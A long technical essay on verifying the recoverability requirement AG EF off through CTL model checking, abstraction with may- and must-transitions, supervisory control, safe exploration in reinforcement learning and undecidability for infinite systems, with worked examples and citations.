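*Temporal Logic + CTL Model Checking* (Könighofer, 2024) works through a case that is harder to judge by eye. Two processes share a resource, and each can be idle, waiting for it or using it. The model has eight reachable states, and from each the system can return to the state where both processes are idle and the resource is free.

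The two searches correspond to two fixed points:

AG EF off = νY. ( (μZ. off ∨ EX Z) ∧ AX Y )

The inner part, with μ, is the smallest set Z that contains every off state and every state with a step into Z. A program computes it by starting from the empty set and adding states, which is the backward search. The outer part, with ν, is the largest set Y of states that belong to the inner set and whose steps all lead into Y. A program computes it by starting from the full set of states and removing those that fail either condition.

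For Model B, the inner set is {O, W, R, C1}. The outer calculation removes W, because W has a step to C2. It then removes R, whose only step leads to W, and then C1, which has a step to R, leaving only O. A machine under repair in R can still be shut down, but AG EF off is false there because the machine's next state is W, from which it can step into the trap at C2.

### What the check costs

Each search looks at each state and each step at most once, so the running time grows linearly with the size of the graph. But people usually describe a model by its variables or by a program instead of writing out the graph, and n yes-or-no variables can produce 2ⁿ states. In a master's thesis, *Extended Liveness Capabilities For Synthesis In CIF*, Beijloos (2025) mentions a Dutch bridge whose controller must handle 8.4 × 10²⁵ possible states.

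The problem is PSPACE-complete in the length of such a description. A program can solve it using memory polynomial in that length, and it is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

The memory bound holds because a program can go through the states one at a time, checking whether the start can reach each state and whether that state can reach the target. To check whether a path of up to 2ᵏ steps leads from one state to another, the program tries every possible midpoint and checks each half the same way, reusing the memory. The problem is PSPACE-hard because it can encode a standard PSPACE-complete problem, which is whether a deterministic program with limited memory ever accepts its input. Such a program follows only one path, so if its accepting state loops to itself, AG EF accept is true exactly when the program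 accepts. The same argument applies to EF accept, so in this sense the full requirement is no harder to check than simple reachability.

Many tools store a whole set of states as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that represents a logical formula, instead of listing each state. One operation then performs a complete round of the search. This often works well for engineered systems, but the diagrams can grow too large.

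### Evidence for the answer

Könighofer asks that a counterexample be finite and easy for a person to understand. A counterexample to AG EF off needs a path to the trap and a proof that no path leads from the trap to off. The proof can be a set of states that contains the trap, contains no off state and has no step leading out. In Model B the set is {C2}. If the set has millions of members, a formula can describe it, such as "the channel is cut and the repair port is dead". A reviewer then checks that no step makes the formula false and that no off state satisfies it.

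A success deserves evidence too, since the checking program might have a bug. The certificate is a set I of states, together with a rank r(s) for each state s in I, where every rank is a whole number of at least 0. It has to meet two conditions:

1. I contains every starting state, and every step from a state in I leads to a state in I.
2. Every state s in I is labelled "off" or has at least one step to a state t in I with r(t) < r(s).

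By the first condition, I includes every reachable state. By the second, the system can keep lowering its rank until it reaches off, because whole numbers cannot fall for ever. Together they prove AG EF off. For Model A, take I to be all four states, with these ranks:

| State | Rank | Every step leads to | Step that lowers the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | O | none needed |
| W | 1 | W, O, C | W to O |
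| R | 2 | W | R to W |
| C | 3 | C, R | C to R |

The set I contains the starting state W, every state in the third column is also in I, and the last column lists a step to a state of lower rank wherever one is needed. Model B has no certificate because any suitable I would contain W and therefore C2, and C2 has no step to a state of lower rank.

Every finite model that satisfies the requirement has a certificate, because the reachable states, ranked by their distance from the target, always form one. Other certificates are often more convenient, since the ranks need not be distances and the set of states may include unreachable ones if that makes it easier to describe. With more care, the idea extends to infinite models. An operator can also use the ranks to shut the system down from any state in the set, by always taking a step that lowers the rank.

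### Repairing the model

If the model fails the check, a tool can look for a change that would make it pass. *Abstract Model Repair* (Chatzieleftheriou, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2015) defines the task as finding a model that satisfies the formula and differs as little as possible from the original. Model B needs only one change, either deleting the step into C2 or adding one out of it. The engineer can't determine from the number of changes which of these is physically possible. A tool allowed to edit labels could even label C2 "off", making the formula true without changing the machine.

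Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) repair program code in a similar way in *Computation Tree Logic Guided Program Repair*. One example program must eventually set a variable y to 5 but can get stuck in a loop first. Their tool offers two patches, one that sets y and exits before the loop and one that sets y inside the loop. Both satisfy the formula, so a programmer still has to choose between them. The tool repaired every bug it detected, but its analysis was accurate on only 56.6% of a set of small programs with complex loops, and on 88.5% of a real-world set.

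### Supervisors that keep a way back

Control engineers often cannot add steps to the machine they are given, but they can forbid some. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham built a theory of this in the 1980s. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) explains it for newcomers. A supervisor watches the machine and can prevent some events, but it cannot make events happen. It can disable controllable events, such as starting a motor, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a customer pressing a button.

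The designer marks some states as satisfactory stopping points. A supervisor is non-blocking if, from every state the machine can reach under the supervisor's control, some path leads to a marked state. This is the property AG EF marked, applied to the machine and supervisor together.

Forbidding everything is no solution, because it can also block the way to a marked state. Ehlers and colleagues prove that if any safe and non-blocking supervisor exists, there is exactly one that permits the most, and it forbids an event only when it has to. A program can find it with a loop:

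1. Start with all the states that meet the safety requirements.
2. Remove every state that cannot reach a marked state through the remaining ones.
3. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable step leads to a removed state.
4. Repeat 2 and 3 until nothing changes.
5. If the starting state is still there, forbid every controllable step into a removed state. Otherwise no supervisor exists.

The repetition is necessary because each removal can cut the only path from some other state.

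In Model B, let O be the marked state. The loop first removes C2. If the step from W to C2 is controllable (such as a software command that disables both the stop channel and the repair port), the loop removes no other states. The supervisor forbids that step, and the remaining states satisfy the requirement.

If the step is a hardware fault, it is uncontrollable, so W must be removed as well. R and C1 can then no longer reach O and must also be removed. The removed states include the starting state, so no supervisor exists. The engineer has to change the machine, either by adding a way out of C2, such as a second repair port, or by redesigning the hardware so that the fault cannot happen. With a new step from C2 to R, assigning rank 0 to O, 1 to W, 2 to R, and 3 to both C1 and C2 certifies the result.

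The loop sometimes forbids steps that look harmless. In an example from Beijloos, a machine counts upwards from 0 and can return to its marked state only when the count is 6 or 7. The written safety requirement is that the count stay below 10, but the synthesised supervisor stops the count at 7 because a machine that reached 8 could never return to its marked state.

### A lock gate that could no longer move

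If a model has several marked states, non-blocking guarantees only that at least one of them can always be reached. Beijloos describes a case in which Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch infrastructure agency, was testing requirements for a waterway lock. Its engineers added a rule that the motor opening the upper gate must never run while a sensor reports the lower gate open. The resulting supervisor was non-blocking, but it allowed the lock to reach states from which a gate could no longer open or close. Both "open" and "closed" were marked, so a gate stuck in either position was already in a marked state.

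The remedy is a separate requirement for each position, AG EF open and AG EF closed. Beijloos built support for such requirements into the synthesis program of CIF, an open-source modelling language and toolset, and also tried expressing them with CIF's existing constructs. The built-in version was on average 7.6 times faster on 15 benchmark models.

Eclipse ESCET's *CIF release notes* (2026) list these "reachability requirements" as a feature since version 10.0 (December 2025). Version 13.0 (September 2026) adds options to limit which states the requirement covers, which states the path may pass through and how many steps it may take. An engineer can therefore specify the harmless routes and step limits described earlier and have the tool construct a supervisor that guarantees them.

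As the lock shows, adding a safety rule can make a system unrecoverable, because the rule removes steps and one of them may have been the only way back. Anyone who adds a rule therefore has to run the recoverability check again.

### A trained policy removes steps

An agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, also removes steps. For example, Model A satisfies AG EF off, but not under the earlier policy that never takes the step from C to R.

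A policy can also make the combined system satisfy the requirement when the environment alone does not. In Model B, this happens if the step from W to C2 is the agent's own choice and the policy never takes it. Checking the environment alone therefore can't show whether the trained agent meets or violates the requirement. The engineer has to check the environment and policy together, keeping the steps that belong to other people, such as an operator pressing the stop button. If the policy has a memory, the model's states must include the memory's contents.

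Control engineers know a milder version of this problem. A supervisor restricts which events are allowed, and a controller then picks one of them, so the controller might never pick the event that leads back. CIF has a separate check for "non-blocking under control", according to its release notes.

Many policies that choose at random give every action some probability, however small. Such a policy removes no steps, so the check would succeed even if the agent almost never took the step from C to R. A cautious engineer can keep every possible step when searching for states the agent might reach, but ignore very unlikely steps when searching for a way back.

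If an operator can replace the policy at any time, recovery can use any action available to the machine, including those the current policy never takes. The system then fails the check only if the current policy can reach a state from which no policy could recover. This is a weaker requirement, and it assumes that the operator can still install the replacement, which a cut channel might prevent.

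### Exploring without getting stuck

Research on safe exploration also uses one policy to go out and another to come back. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions. When Moldovan and Abbeel published *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), most exploration methods assumed that the agent could get from any state to any other. They pointed out that this is false of most physical systems. For example, a helicopter cannot fly back to where it started after it crashes.

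A policy is δ-safe if an agent that follows it until somebody recalls it at a random time, and then switches to a return policy, gets home with probability at least δ. This probability is averaged over chance events, the recall time and the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works.

This is more lenient than AG EF home because the agent may take a small enough risk of entering a trap. It is also stricter, because the agent needs a return policy that is likely to work given what it knows, not just a path home. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, two environments are equally likely, and each has a way home from a certain state, but by a different route. EF home is true at that state in both environments, yet an agent that does not know which one it is in has no return policy that works in both.

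They also show why a list of safe states and actions is not enough. The same action can be part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one, because a small risk may be acceptable once but not repeatedly.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so the algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It first finds the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that keeps a lower bound on the chance of return above δ. The test simulated a rover on real Martian terrain data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and struggle to leave. With no safety constraint, it soon got stuck in one, having reduced the entropy (uncertainty) of its map by 3,214. The reduction was 7,680 with δ at 0.98 and 35,975 with δ at 0.70. Staying recoverable helped the rover learn, although planning each step took 5.9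 seconds with δ at 0.98, compared with 1.6 without the constraint.

Four years later, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, reduced the computation needed by checking separately whether a state is safe and whether the agent can return from it. Their agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe, so it estimates safety from measurements at nearby states. It enters a new state only if the state is probably safe, is reachable from the region it already trusts, and has a safe path back to that region. It finds the states with a path back using the backward search from the start of this section, restricted to safe states. They prove that with high probability the agent explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, without getting stuck. The proof depends on each action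 having only one possible outcome and on safety varying smoothly between nearby states.

Recent work keeps the return condition but relaxes the assumptions. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) allows actions with uncertain outcomes, and accepts a state only if the agent has some chance of returning and no chance of leaving the permitted region on the way. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) still requires that the agent can reach every new state and return from it.

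Other methods let the agent act freely and intervene when recovery is in doubt. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a backup policy and proves a bound on the total probability of failure, provided that the backup can keep the system inside a known safe region. The shield in *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) has no such proof. It learns to estimate the chance of returning to the starting conditions, and takes control when the estimate falls below a threshold. The estimate discounts distant returns. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a certain return 100 steps away scores only about 0.37. The shield may therefore block recoverable states, and an error in the estimate could still let the agent enter a state it cannot recover from. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds a rollback operation that reverses harmful steps, and reports over 99%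 fewer catastrophic actions, but rollback works only where something can restore the earlier state.

All the methods that use a recovery policy depend on how good that policy is. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which trained simulated walking robots with a recovery policy always available, claims to reduce falls during training but not to eliminate them. For one robot, recovery controllers below a certain quality led to roughly three times as many falls as ordinary training without one.

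## Checking a simplified model: why over-approximation is not enough

When a model has too many states to search, engineers usually group states and check the smaller model. This is reliable for formulas about all paths, but for AG EF off, the standard way of grouping states can make the formula appear true when it is false, or false when it is true.

### Grouping states

An abstraction sorts the concrete states (those of the real system) into groups and treats each group as a single abstract state. Under the usual rule, group a has a step to group b if at least one state in a has a step to a state in b. A group is a starting state if it contains a concrete starting state. All the states in a group must have the same labels, which become the group's labels. The abstract model is an over-approximation because every path of the real system has a counterpart in the model, which may also have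 paths that the real system lacks.

Grumberg, in *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking*, gives the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose we merge green and yellow into one state, "go". Since green leads to yellow, "go" has a step to itself, and the abstract light can stay on "go" forever. The formula AG AF red, which requires the light to turn red again and again, is therefore false in the abstract model, although it is true of the real light. If this or any other universal formula is true in an over-approximation, it is also true of the real system.

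The only possible error is thus a false alarm, which can be removed by a standard procedure called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). When the formula fails, the tool tests whether the real system can follow the abstract path that violates it. If it can't, the tool splits a group so that the path disappears, then checks the formula again. For the traffic light, the tool would split "go" back into green and yellow, and the formula would hold.

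CEGAR does not work for AG EF off. It stops as soon as the formula holds in the abstract model, but for this formula that proves nothing about the real system. When the formula fails there, CEGAR has no single path to test against the real system, because one path cannot prove that a state is a trap.

### A false pass and a false alarm

The rule allows us to merge C1 and C2 of Model B into one abstract state, C, because both have the label "cut". C has a step to itself and, because C1 can go to R, a step to R. The abstract model is exactly Model A, which satisfies AG EF off, but Model B has a trap because C2 has no way out.

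It is easy to make this mistake by modeling a file store with a single "deleted" state. That state merges files that have a backup with files that don't, so the check will wrongly show that every deleted file can be restored.

Merging states can cause a false alarm. Suppose Model B had no step from W to C2 but had an extra state V, also labelled "working", whose only step leads to C2. V could be a factory test mode that a machine in service never enters. No step leads to V, so the machine can reach only W, C1, R and O, and it satisfies the requirement. Merging W with V gives a state with all of W's steps and V's step to C2. The abstract model is therefore the original Model B, and the check reports a trap that the real machine cannot reach.

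An under-approximation, which leaves out some of the real system's steps, is not enough on its own either. If a simplified version of Model B omits the step from W to C2, perhaps because nobody has seen that fault, the check succeeds and the trap goes unnoticed. If a simplified version of Model A omits the step from C to R, the check fails even though the real machine can always recover.

The requirement needs both kinds of approximation. We should count only steps that certainly exist when checking that off is reachable (EF off), and every step that might exist when checking that this holds in all reachable states (AG). In *Why Waste a Perfectly Good Abstraction?* (2006), Gurfinkel and Chechik prove that if a program's model combines both approximations, any formula true in the model is also true of the program.

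### May-transitions and must-transitions

The combined model has two kinds of transition between abstract states a and b:

- A may-transition leads from a to b if at least one concrete state in a has a step to some state in b.
- A must-transition leads from a to b if every concrete state in a has a step to some state in b. They need not all step to the same one.

Every must-transition is also a may-transition. A label is true in an abstract state if all the state's members have it, false if none do, and unknown if only some do.

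Formulas have the same three possible values:

- EF off is true in a if a path of must-transitions leads from a to a state where "off" is true. It is false if not even may-transitions lead from a to a state where "off" could be true. Otherwise it is unknown.
- AG p is true in a if p is true in every state that may-transitions can reach from a. It is false if a path of must-transitions leads from a to a state where p is false. Otherwise it is unknown. In both clauses, a itself counts as reachable.

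For Model B with C1 and C2 merged into C, this gives:

| Abstract state | May-transitions to | Must-transitions to | EF off |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | O | O | true |
| W | W, O, C | W, O, C | true |
| R | W | W | true |
| C | C, R | C | unknown |

The transition from C to R is not a must-transition, because C2 has no step to R. EF off is therefore not true in C. It is unknown rather than false, because may-transitions lead from C through R and W to O. Since W has a transition to C, AG EF off is also unknown in W.

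The right answer here is "unknown" because the table describes Model A and Model B equally accurately, but the requirement holds in only one of them.

A tool can compute the answer with two ordinary checks, as Godefroid explains in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking* (2014). The pessimistic check uses must-transitions for EF and may-transitions for AG, and treats unknown labels as false:

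νY. ( (μZ. off ∨ EX_must Z) ∧ AX_may Y )

The optimistic check swaps "may" and "must" and treats unknown labels as true. The requirement is true if the pessimistic check succeeds, false if the optimistic check fails, and unknown if neither happens. With C1 and C2 merged, the pessimistic check fails because C is missing from its inner set, while the optimistic check succeeds because its inner set contains all four states. An engineer who only wants to know whether the requirement definitely holds can run the pessimistic check alone.

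To resolve the "unknown", we split C into the states that can go to R and those that can't, which gives C1 and C2 again. EF off is now false in C2, and W has a must-transition to C2, so AG EF off is false.

In a model this small, the split just restores Model B. But suppose C1 and C2 each stood for a thousand kinds of damage, where every kind in C1 allows a repair and no kind in C2 leads out of C2. The same split would then let us settle the question by checking five abstract states instead of 2,003 concrete ones.

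The three values also prevent the false alarm. When W and V are merged, the transition to C2 is only a may-transition, because W has no transition to C2. The answer is "unknown", and it becomes "true" once W and V are separated.

### Why definite answers carry over

Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan, in *Abstraction-based Model Checking using Modal Transition Systems* (2001), wanted to check properties such as whether a user can always restart a service, whatever the input. They use a preservation theorem for modal transition systems, which are models with may- and must-transitions. Under this theorem, any formula that is true or false in the abstract model has the same truth value in the concrete one. The theorem covers all of CTL and the modal µ-calculus, a larger logic that can express the fixed points above directly.

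The theorem requires a list of pairs, each with a concrete state and an abstract state, that includes the starting states and meets three conditions:

1. Every label that is true or false in the abstract state has the same value in the concrete state.
2. A may-transition matches every concrete step, and the two resulting states are also a pair.
3. A concrete step matches every must-transition, and the two resulting states are also a pair.

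Grouping states by the rules above always produces such a list, which simply pairs each concrete state with its group.

To prove this for AG EF off, suppose the answer is "true", and take any state s that the real system can reach. By condition 2, may-transitions reach the group containing s, so EF off is true there and a path of must-transitions leads from the group to an off state. By condition 3, the real system can follow that path from s, one step at a time, so s is not a trap.

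If the answer is "false", a path of must-transitions leads from a starting group to a group where EF off is false. The real system can follow that path. If it could still reach off from the end of it, condition 2 would give a path of may-transitions to a group where off could be true, and EF off would not be false. So the real system can reach a trap.

Condition 2 alone means that the abstract system simulates the real one in the ordinary sense, and condition 3 means that the real system simulates the abstract one. Models A and B simulate each other, but they need a different list of pairs for each direction, whereas the theorem requires one list that works for both.

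### Why not use bisimulation?

Bisimulation also preserves the requirement, and it needs neither the third truth value nor a second kind of transition. But it allows much less merging, because merged states must match each other even in behaviour unrelated to shutdown. Godefroid and colleagues consider bisimulation too restrictive for compact abstractions.

Suppose W in Model A stands for a thousand working states, one for each job the machine can do. An operator can stop the machine during any job, but the cable can come loose only during some of them. Bisimulation requires separate states for these risky jobs and the rest, then for jobs that can lead directly to a risky job and jobs that can't, and so on, possibly until every job has its own state. With may- and must-transitions, a single state can cover all thousand jobs. It has a must-transition to O and a may-transition to C, which are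 enough to check the requirement.

### What the extra precision costs

A tool usually builds an abstraction of a program from a list of predicates, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the port is dead" or "x is positive". It puts two concrete states in the same group if every predicate has the same value in both, so n predicates give up to 2ⁿ groups. The tool then uses a theorem prover to check for transitions between groups. There is a may-transition from group a to group b if at least one state in a can step into b, and a must-transition if every state in a can.

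Godefroid and colleagues show that computing the must-transitions takes no more computation in the worst case than computing the may-transitions, which ordinary abstraction already needs. If the prover can't reach an answer, the tool keeps the may-transition and leaves out the must-transition. This can turn a definite answer into "unknown" but can't produce a wrong one.

Three-valued checking sometimes gives "unknown" when the abstract model contains enough information to decide. For example, if p is unknown, so is "p or not p", even though that formula is true in every concrete system. Godefroid describes a "thorough" check that avoids this by testing whether the formula has the same truth value in every concrete system that fits the abstract model. For CTL, every known method for the thorough check can take time exponential in the length of the formula, whereas the ordinary check takes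 linear time.

The ordinary check is enough for AG EF off. Godefroid reports that it always agrees with the thorough check when, once the negations are moved next to the labels, no label occurs both with and without a negation. "Off" occurs only once in this formula, so an answer of "unknown" means that the abstract model fits some systems that satisfy the requirement and others that violate it. This result doesn't cover the undo formula, AG(x=v → AG EF x=v), which contains both "not x=v" and "x=v" when written without the arrow. For that formula, the ordinary check might give "unknown" where the thorough check would give a definite answer.

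Grumberg applies the three values to systems made of several parts. Each part is an abstraction of the whole system, but all its transitions are may-transitions, because another part could block any of them. Without must-transitions, checking one part alone establishes little about AG EF off, and it can show a failure only if off is unreachable from the initial state. If the result is unknown, the method combines only the portions of the parts that the unknown result depends on, so the tool need not build the whole system.

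### Splitting states can lose proofs

After an "unknown" result, the tool must choose which group to split. *Monotonic Abstraction-Refinement for CTL* (Shoham and Grumberg, 2004) gives an algorithm that finds the source of the uncertainty, which is always either an unknown label or a may-transition that is not a must-transition. In the merged Model B, the source is the transition from C to R, so the tool splits C into the states that have a transition to R and those that don't.

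The earlier paper *A Game-Based Framework for CTL Counterexamples and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement* (2003) presents a method that splits only the part of the model where answers are still unknown and reuses the definite answers from previous rounds.

A finer model with may- and must-transitions can settle fewer questions than a coarser one. Suppose Model A is itself an abstraction, in which R stands for two kinds of repair. After one kind the machine restarts on mains power, and after the other it restarts on battery. R has a must-transition to W, and AG EF off is true. Now somebody splits W into "working on mains" and "working on battery", perhaps to check a different formula. Some repairs lead to one new state and some to the other, so R now has only may-transitions. EF off becomes unknown in R, and so does AG EF off, even though an operator can switch the machine off on either kind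 of power.

Godefroid and colleagues noticed the problem and proposed keeping coarser states alongside the finer ones. In the example, the model would keep the old W and R's must-transition to it. The old proof would still hold, but Shoham and Grumberg show that keeping the coarser states isn't enough to make full use of the new detail.

In their example, a program receives a positive number x and adds 1 or 2 to it, depending on how large it is. A loop then sets x to −1 if x is odd and adds 1 if x is even. The question is whether x can ever stop being positive. The tool can't decide this by tracking only whether x is positive, so it splits the states according to whether x is odd. Inside the loop, an odd x must then become −1 and an even x must become odd. But the start has no must-transition to "odd" or to "even", because the result of the first addition depends on the size of x. It does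 have a must-transition to the old state "x is positive", but that state doesn't determine what happens next, so the answer is still "unknown".

Their remedy is a must-transition to a set of states, which they call a hyper-transition. An abstract state a has a must hyper-transition to a set of abstract states if every concrete state in a has a step into at least one member of the set. In the program, the start has one to {odd, even}. In the machine, R has one to {working on mains, working on battery}. When evaluating EF off, a tool may use a hyper-transition only if EF off is already true in every member of the set, because the real system might end up in any of them. Both working states have a must-transition to O, so EF off is true in R again.

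With hyper-transitions, refinement is monotonic, so a formula with a definite answer keeps it after every further split. If the concrete model is finite, Shoham and Grumberg's procedure always ends in "true" or "false". Some infinite systems satisfy a formula that cannot be proved using any finite model with ordinary must-transitions.

The number of possible hyper-transitions can grow exponentially with the number of abstract states. Shoham and Grumberg first limited this by deriving new hyper-transitions from those of the previous round. Their later method, in *3-Valued Abstraction* (2006), computes hyper-transitions only when the check needs them. For EF off, the backward search changes only slightly. In each round of the search, the tool adds every abstract state whose members all have a step into the set collected so far. The running time grows with the square of the number of abstract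 states, as it does with ordinary transitions.

### How answers change under ordinary refinement

Many tools have only one kind of transition, so it matters how far their answers can be trusted as the model becomes more detailed. One example is the machine with the factory test mode V, which does satisfy the requirement.

| Groups | Resulting model | AG EF off, ordinary check | AG EF off, three-valued check |
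|---|---|---|---|
| W with V, C1 with C2 | Model A | true | unknown |
| W with V | Model B | false | unknown |
| none | the real machine | true | true |

The ordinary check returns true, then false, then true again. The first result is correct only by coincidence, because the coarse model hides C2.

Piribauer and Zschuppe ask which general laws such changes obey. They treat "in some refinement" and "in every refinement" as logical operators that apply to any CTL formula, and they look for statements that hold whatever the formula is. For the finite abstractions of a given system, the laws include these:

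- If a formula is true now, it is true in some refinement. (The current model counts as a refinement of itself.)
- A refinement of a refinement is also a refinement.
- If some refinement makes a formula true for good, then every other refinement can still be refined further into a model where the formula is true.

The third law means that an unlucky choice of split never permanently rules out the right answer. But Piribauer and Zschuppe construct a system whose finite abstractions obey only these laws and their logical consequences (the logic S4.2), so one cannot rely on any others in general.

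S4.2 lacks the law that a formula's truth value must eventually stop changing. Under this law, if every refinement can be refined further to make a formula true, then some refinement makes it true and all further refinements keep it true. The law holds when the real system is itself one of the abstractions, as it is for any finite system. It can fail for finite abstractions of an infinite system, and a formula can then switch between true and false without end. An engineer who sees AG EF off hold in ten successive refinements of an ordinary abstraction therefore can't conclude that it will hold in the eleventh.

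Different laws hold when there is no fixed system behind the abstraction, as in the early stages of a design. The law requiring changes to stop eventually does hold in this case, but the third law in the list fails, because one refinement of the abstraction can make a formula permanently true while another makes it permanently false.

### Tools

Three-valued checking has existed since around 2000, but few tools use it. Onderka and Ratschan know of only one earlier tool that is available, and suspect that the complexity of the theory has discouraged people.

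That tool is Yasm, which Gurfinkel and Chechik built to check software. It stores both approximations in a single model by giving each transition one of four values, depending on whether it appears in the over-approximation, the under-approximation, both or neither. One of their examples is a C program that sets x to 0, tests whether x is positive, and reaches the same line of code whichever way the test goes. Given the claim that the program never reaches that line, a tool based on CEGAR finds an abstract path to it but needs more information about x to confirm that the path is real. Yasm can reject the claim immediately, because the line is reachable on either branch. Gurfinkel and Chechik report that Yasm is comparable in speed to SLAM and BLAST, two well-known CEGAR tools.

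Onderka and Ratschan needed operations on individual bits to check machine code, and they say Yasm does not support them. Their own tool, machine-check, splits inputs instead of states, which also avoids the problem of lost must-transitions.

### Splitting inputs instead of states

In machine-check, a function computes the next state from the current state and an input, such as the position of the landing-gear lever. Each bit of a state or an input is 0, 1 or X, where X means "either". The tool starts from the initial state, sets every input bit to X, and computes the states that follow. If the answer is "unknown", the tool picks an input bit at one of the states, tries 0 and 1 separately, and recomputes the model from there.

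Every transition in such a model is a must-transition, because the system can, from any concrete state it is in, receive one of the inputs that the abstract input covers and move to a state that belongs to the next abstract state. The abstract inputs at each state together cover every possible input, so the model also includes every real step. May- and must-transitions are therefore the same, and only the labels remain uncertain. In state X01, for example, the leading bit is unknown, so a label that depends on it is unknown too.

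A single split is enough to find the trap in the landing-gear controller. The tool has to treat the lever's two positions separately just after the restart in state 000. Onderka and Ratschan needed several rounds to work through the same example by splitting states, even with hyper-transitions. They note that such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of splits.

They prove that the method never gives a wrong definite answer, never loses a definite answer through refinement, and always reaches one if the sets of abstract states and inputs are finite. (The proofs assume that the refinements meet certain conditions, which machine-check is designed to satisfy.)

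### A bug in 61 words of machine code

Onderka and Ratschan tested the tool on a program they had previously used in a physical device. The program calibrates an oscillator, a circuit whose frequency depends on an 8-bit output value, and compiles to 61 instruction words for the ATmega328P microcontroller. They replaced the device's measurements and controls with simple reads and writes but left the calibration procedure unchanged.

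The program finds the right output value by binary search. Starting with the most significant bit, it sets a bit to 1, writes the value to the output and measures the frequency. If the frequency is too high, it changes the bit back to 0 in memory, but the corrected value reaches the output only when the program tries the next bit. After testing the last bit, the program leaves the loop without writing any correction, so the last bit of the output is always 1.

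The recovery property required that the program could always return to the start of its main loop with the output at its initial value, 0. This was impossible after one calibration, so the check failed. The effect was mild, since the device behaved as if it had 7 bits of precision instead of 8. Onderka and Ratschan doubt that anyone would have noticed the problem without formal verification, unless the lost precision had caused trouble. The fix is a single line that writes the final value before the program leaves the loop.

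They also made an enlarged version of the program, with and without the bug. It reads 64 bits of irrelevant input at the start and later stores 8-bit inputs but uses only one bit of each. This gives it more than 2⁸⁰ reachable states.

| Program | Recovery property | Refinements | Abstract states at the end | Processor time (s) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fails | 513 | 13,059 | 8.04 | 42.62 |
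| Fixed | holds | 513 | 13,059 | 7.32 | 42.75 |
| Enlarged | fails | 770 | 17,333 | 29.6 | 72.69 |
| Enlarged and fixed | holds | 771 | 17,330 | 27.53 | 73.27 |

The times exclude a preliminary check that the program never executes an instruction missing from the microcontroller model. Without that check, the other results would mean little. The check took 6 to 26 seconds, so each version needed less than a minute in total.

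The enlarged program is less challenging than the number 2⁸⁰ suggests, because almost all the additional states differ only in data that the program never uses, which can stay X throughout. Onderka and Ratschan say that the original program might be small enough to verify without abstraction.

A separate experiment shows more clearly where the method helps. It used artificial systems built from three parts: a value v that records the largest input so far, a variable that stores an unused input, and a counter that has no effect on v. In the recoverable version, a reset input can return v to 0. The property checked was AG EF(v=0). Without abstraction, the running time grew exponentially with the size of each part. Splitting inputs only when necessary removed the exponential growth due to the unused input. Also replacing computed bits with X until the tool needed them removed the growth due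 to the counter. In the recoverable version, with either technique, the time still rose steeply with the size of v, on which the requirement depends, and the check was slower than without abstraction.

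## Infinite state spaces: what cannot be decided and what can be certified

Given enough time and memory, a program can always decide whether a finite model satisfies AG EF off. No program can do this for every model containing something that can grow without limit, such as a whole number, a queue or a stack of unfinished function calls. Engineers can still prove many individual cases.

### Why no procedure works for every program

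If a program Q that needs no input halts, running it and waiting will confirm this. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no reliable procedure can confirm, for every program that never halts, that it never halts. Two machines built around Q extend this result to AG EF off.

- One machine runs Q and switches off if Q halts, and has no other way to reach off. AG EF off is true of it exactly when Q halts. A procedure that could refute every false case of AG EF off would therefore also confirm that Q never halts, whenever that is so.
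- The other machine runs Q with a working off switch, but disables the switch for good if Q halts. AG EF off is true of it exactly when Q never halts. A procedure that could confirm every true case of AG EF off would again confirm that Q never halts.

So neither procedure can exist. Simpler requirements are easier to check. If a machine can reach an error state, a search through longer and longer runs will eventually find it, so a tool can refute every false safety claim. The same search can confirm every true case of EF off.

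Logicians rank such problems in the arithmetical hierarchy by how "for every" and "there is" alternate in front of a condition that a program can check. A safety claim has the form "for every finite run, it contains no error", which puts it in Π₁. AG EF off has the form "for every finite run, there is a continuation that ends in off", which puts it one level higher, in Π₂.

The requirement is also as hard as any problem in Π₂. One of the hardest is deciding whether a given program P, which takes a whole number as input, halts on every input. We can build a machine with a counter n that starts at 0. At each step, the machine can either add 1 to n or stop counting and run P on n. If P halts, the machine switches off and stays off.

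If P halts on every input, the machine can always reach off, because it can stop counting and let P finish. If P runs forever on some input, the machine can count up to that input and start P, and then no path leads to off. So AG EF off is true of the machine exactly when P halts on every input, and even a device that correctly answered every halting question could not decide AG EF off in general.

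These results rule out a method that works for every program, but not a proof for a particular one. An engineer can also avoid the problem by keeping the model finite. *CaMeLoT* (2026) does this for AI agents. It extends CaMeL, a system that produces an agent's full plan before executing any of it. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite transition system and checks CTL properties of it with nuXmv. If a property fails, the plan goes back for repair, up to a fixed number of attempts. For an AG EF property, the result is reliable only if the finite version adds no recovery path that the real plan lacks.

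### An integer that can always return to zero

Suppose an integer x starts at 0 and each step adds or subtracts 1. AG EF x=0 is true because the system can always step back to 0. From 12, for example, it can subtract 1 twelve times. Yet *The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking* (Dams and Namjoshi, 2004) shows that no finite model with may- and must-transitions can prove this property.

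Suppose an abstract model with n states did prove it. Every integer is reachable, so every integer belongs to an abstract state where EF x=0 is true. A path of must-transitions leads from that abstract state to one where x is 0, and the shortest such path has at most n − 1 steps. The real system can follow any path of must-transitions, so every integer could reach 0 in at most n − 1 steps. But the integer n needs n steps, which is a contradiction.

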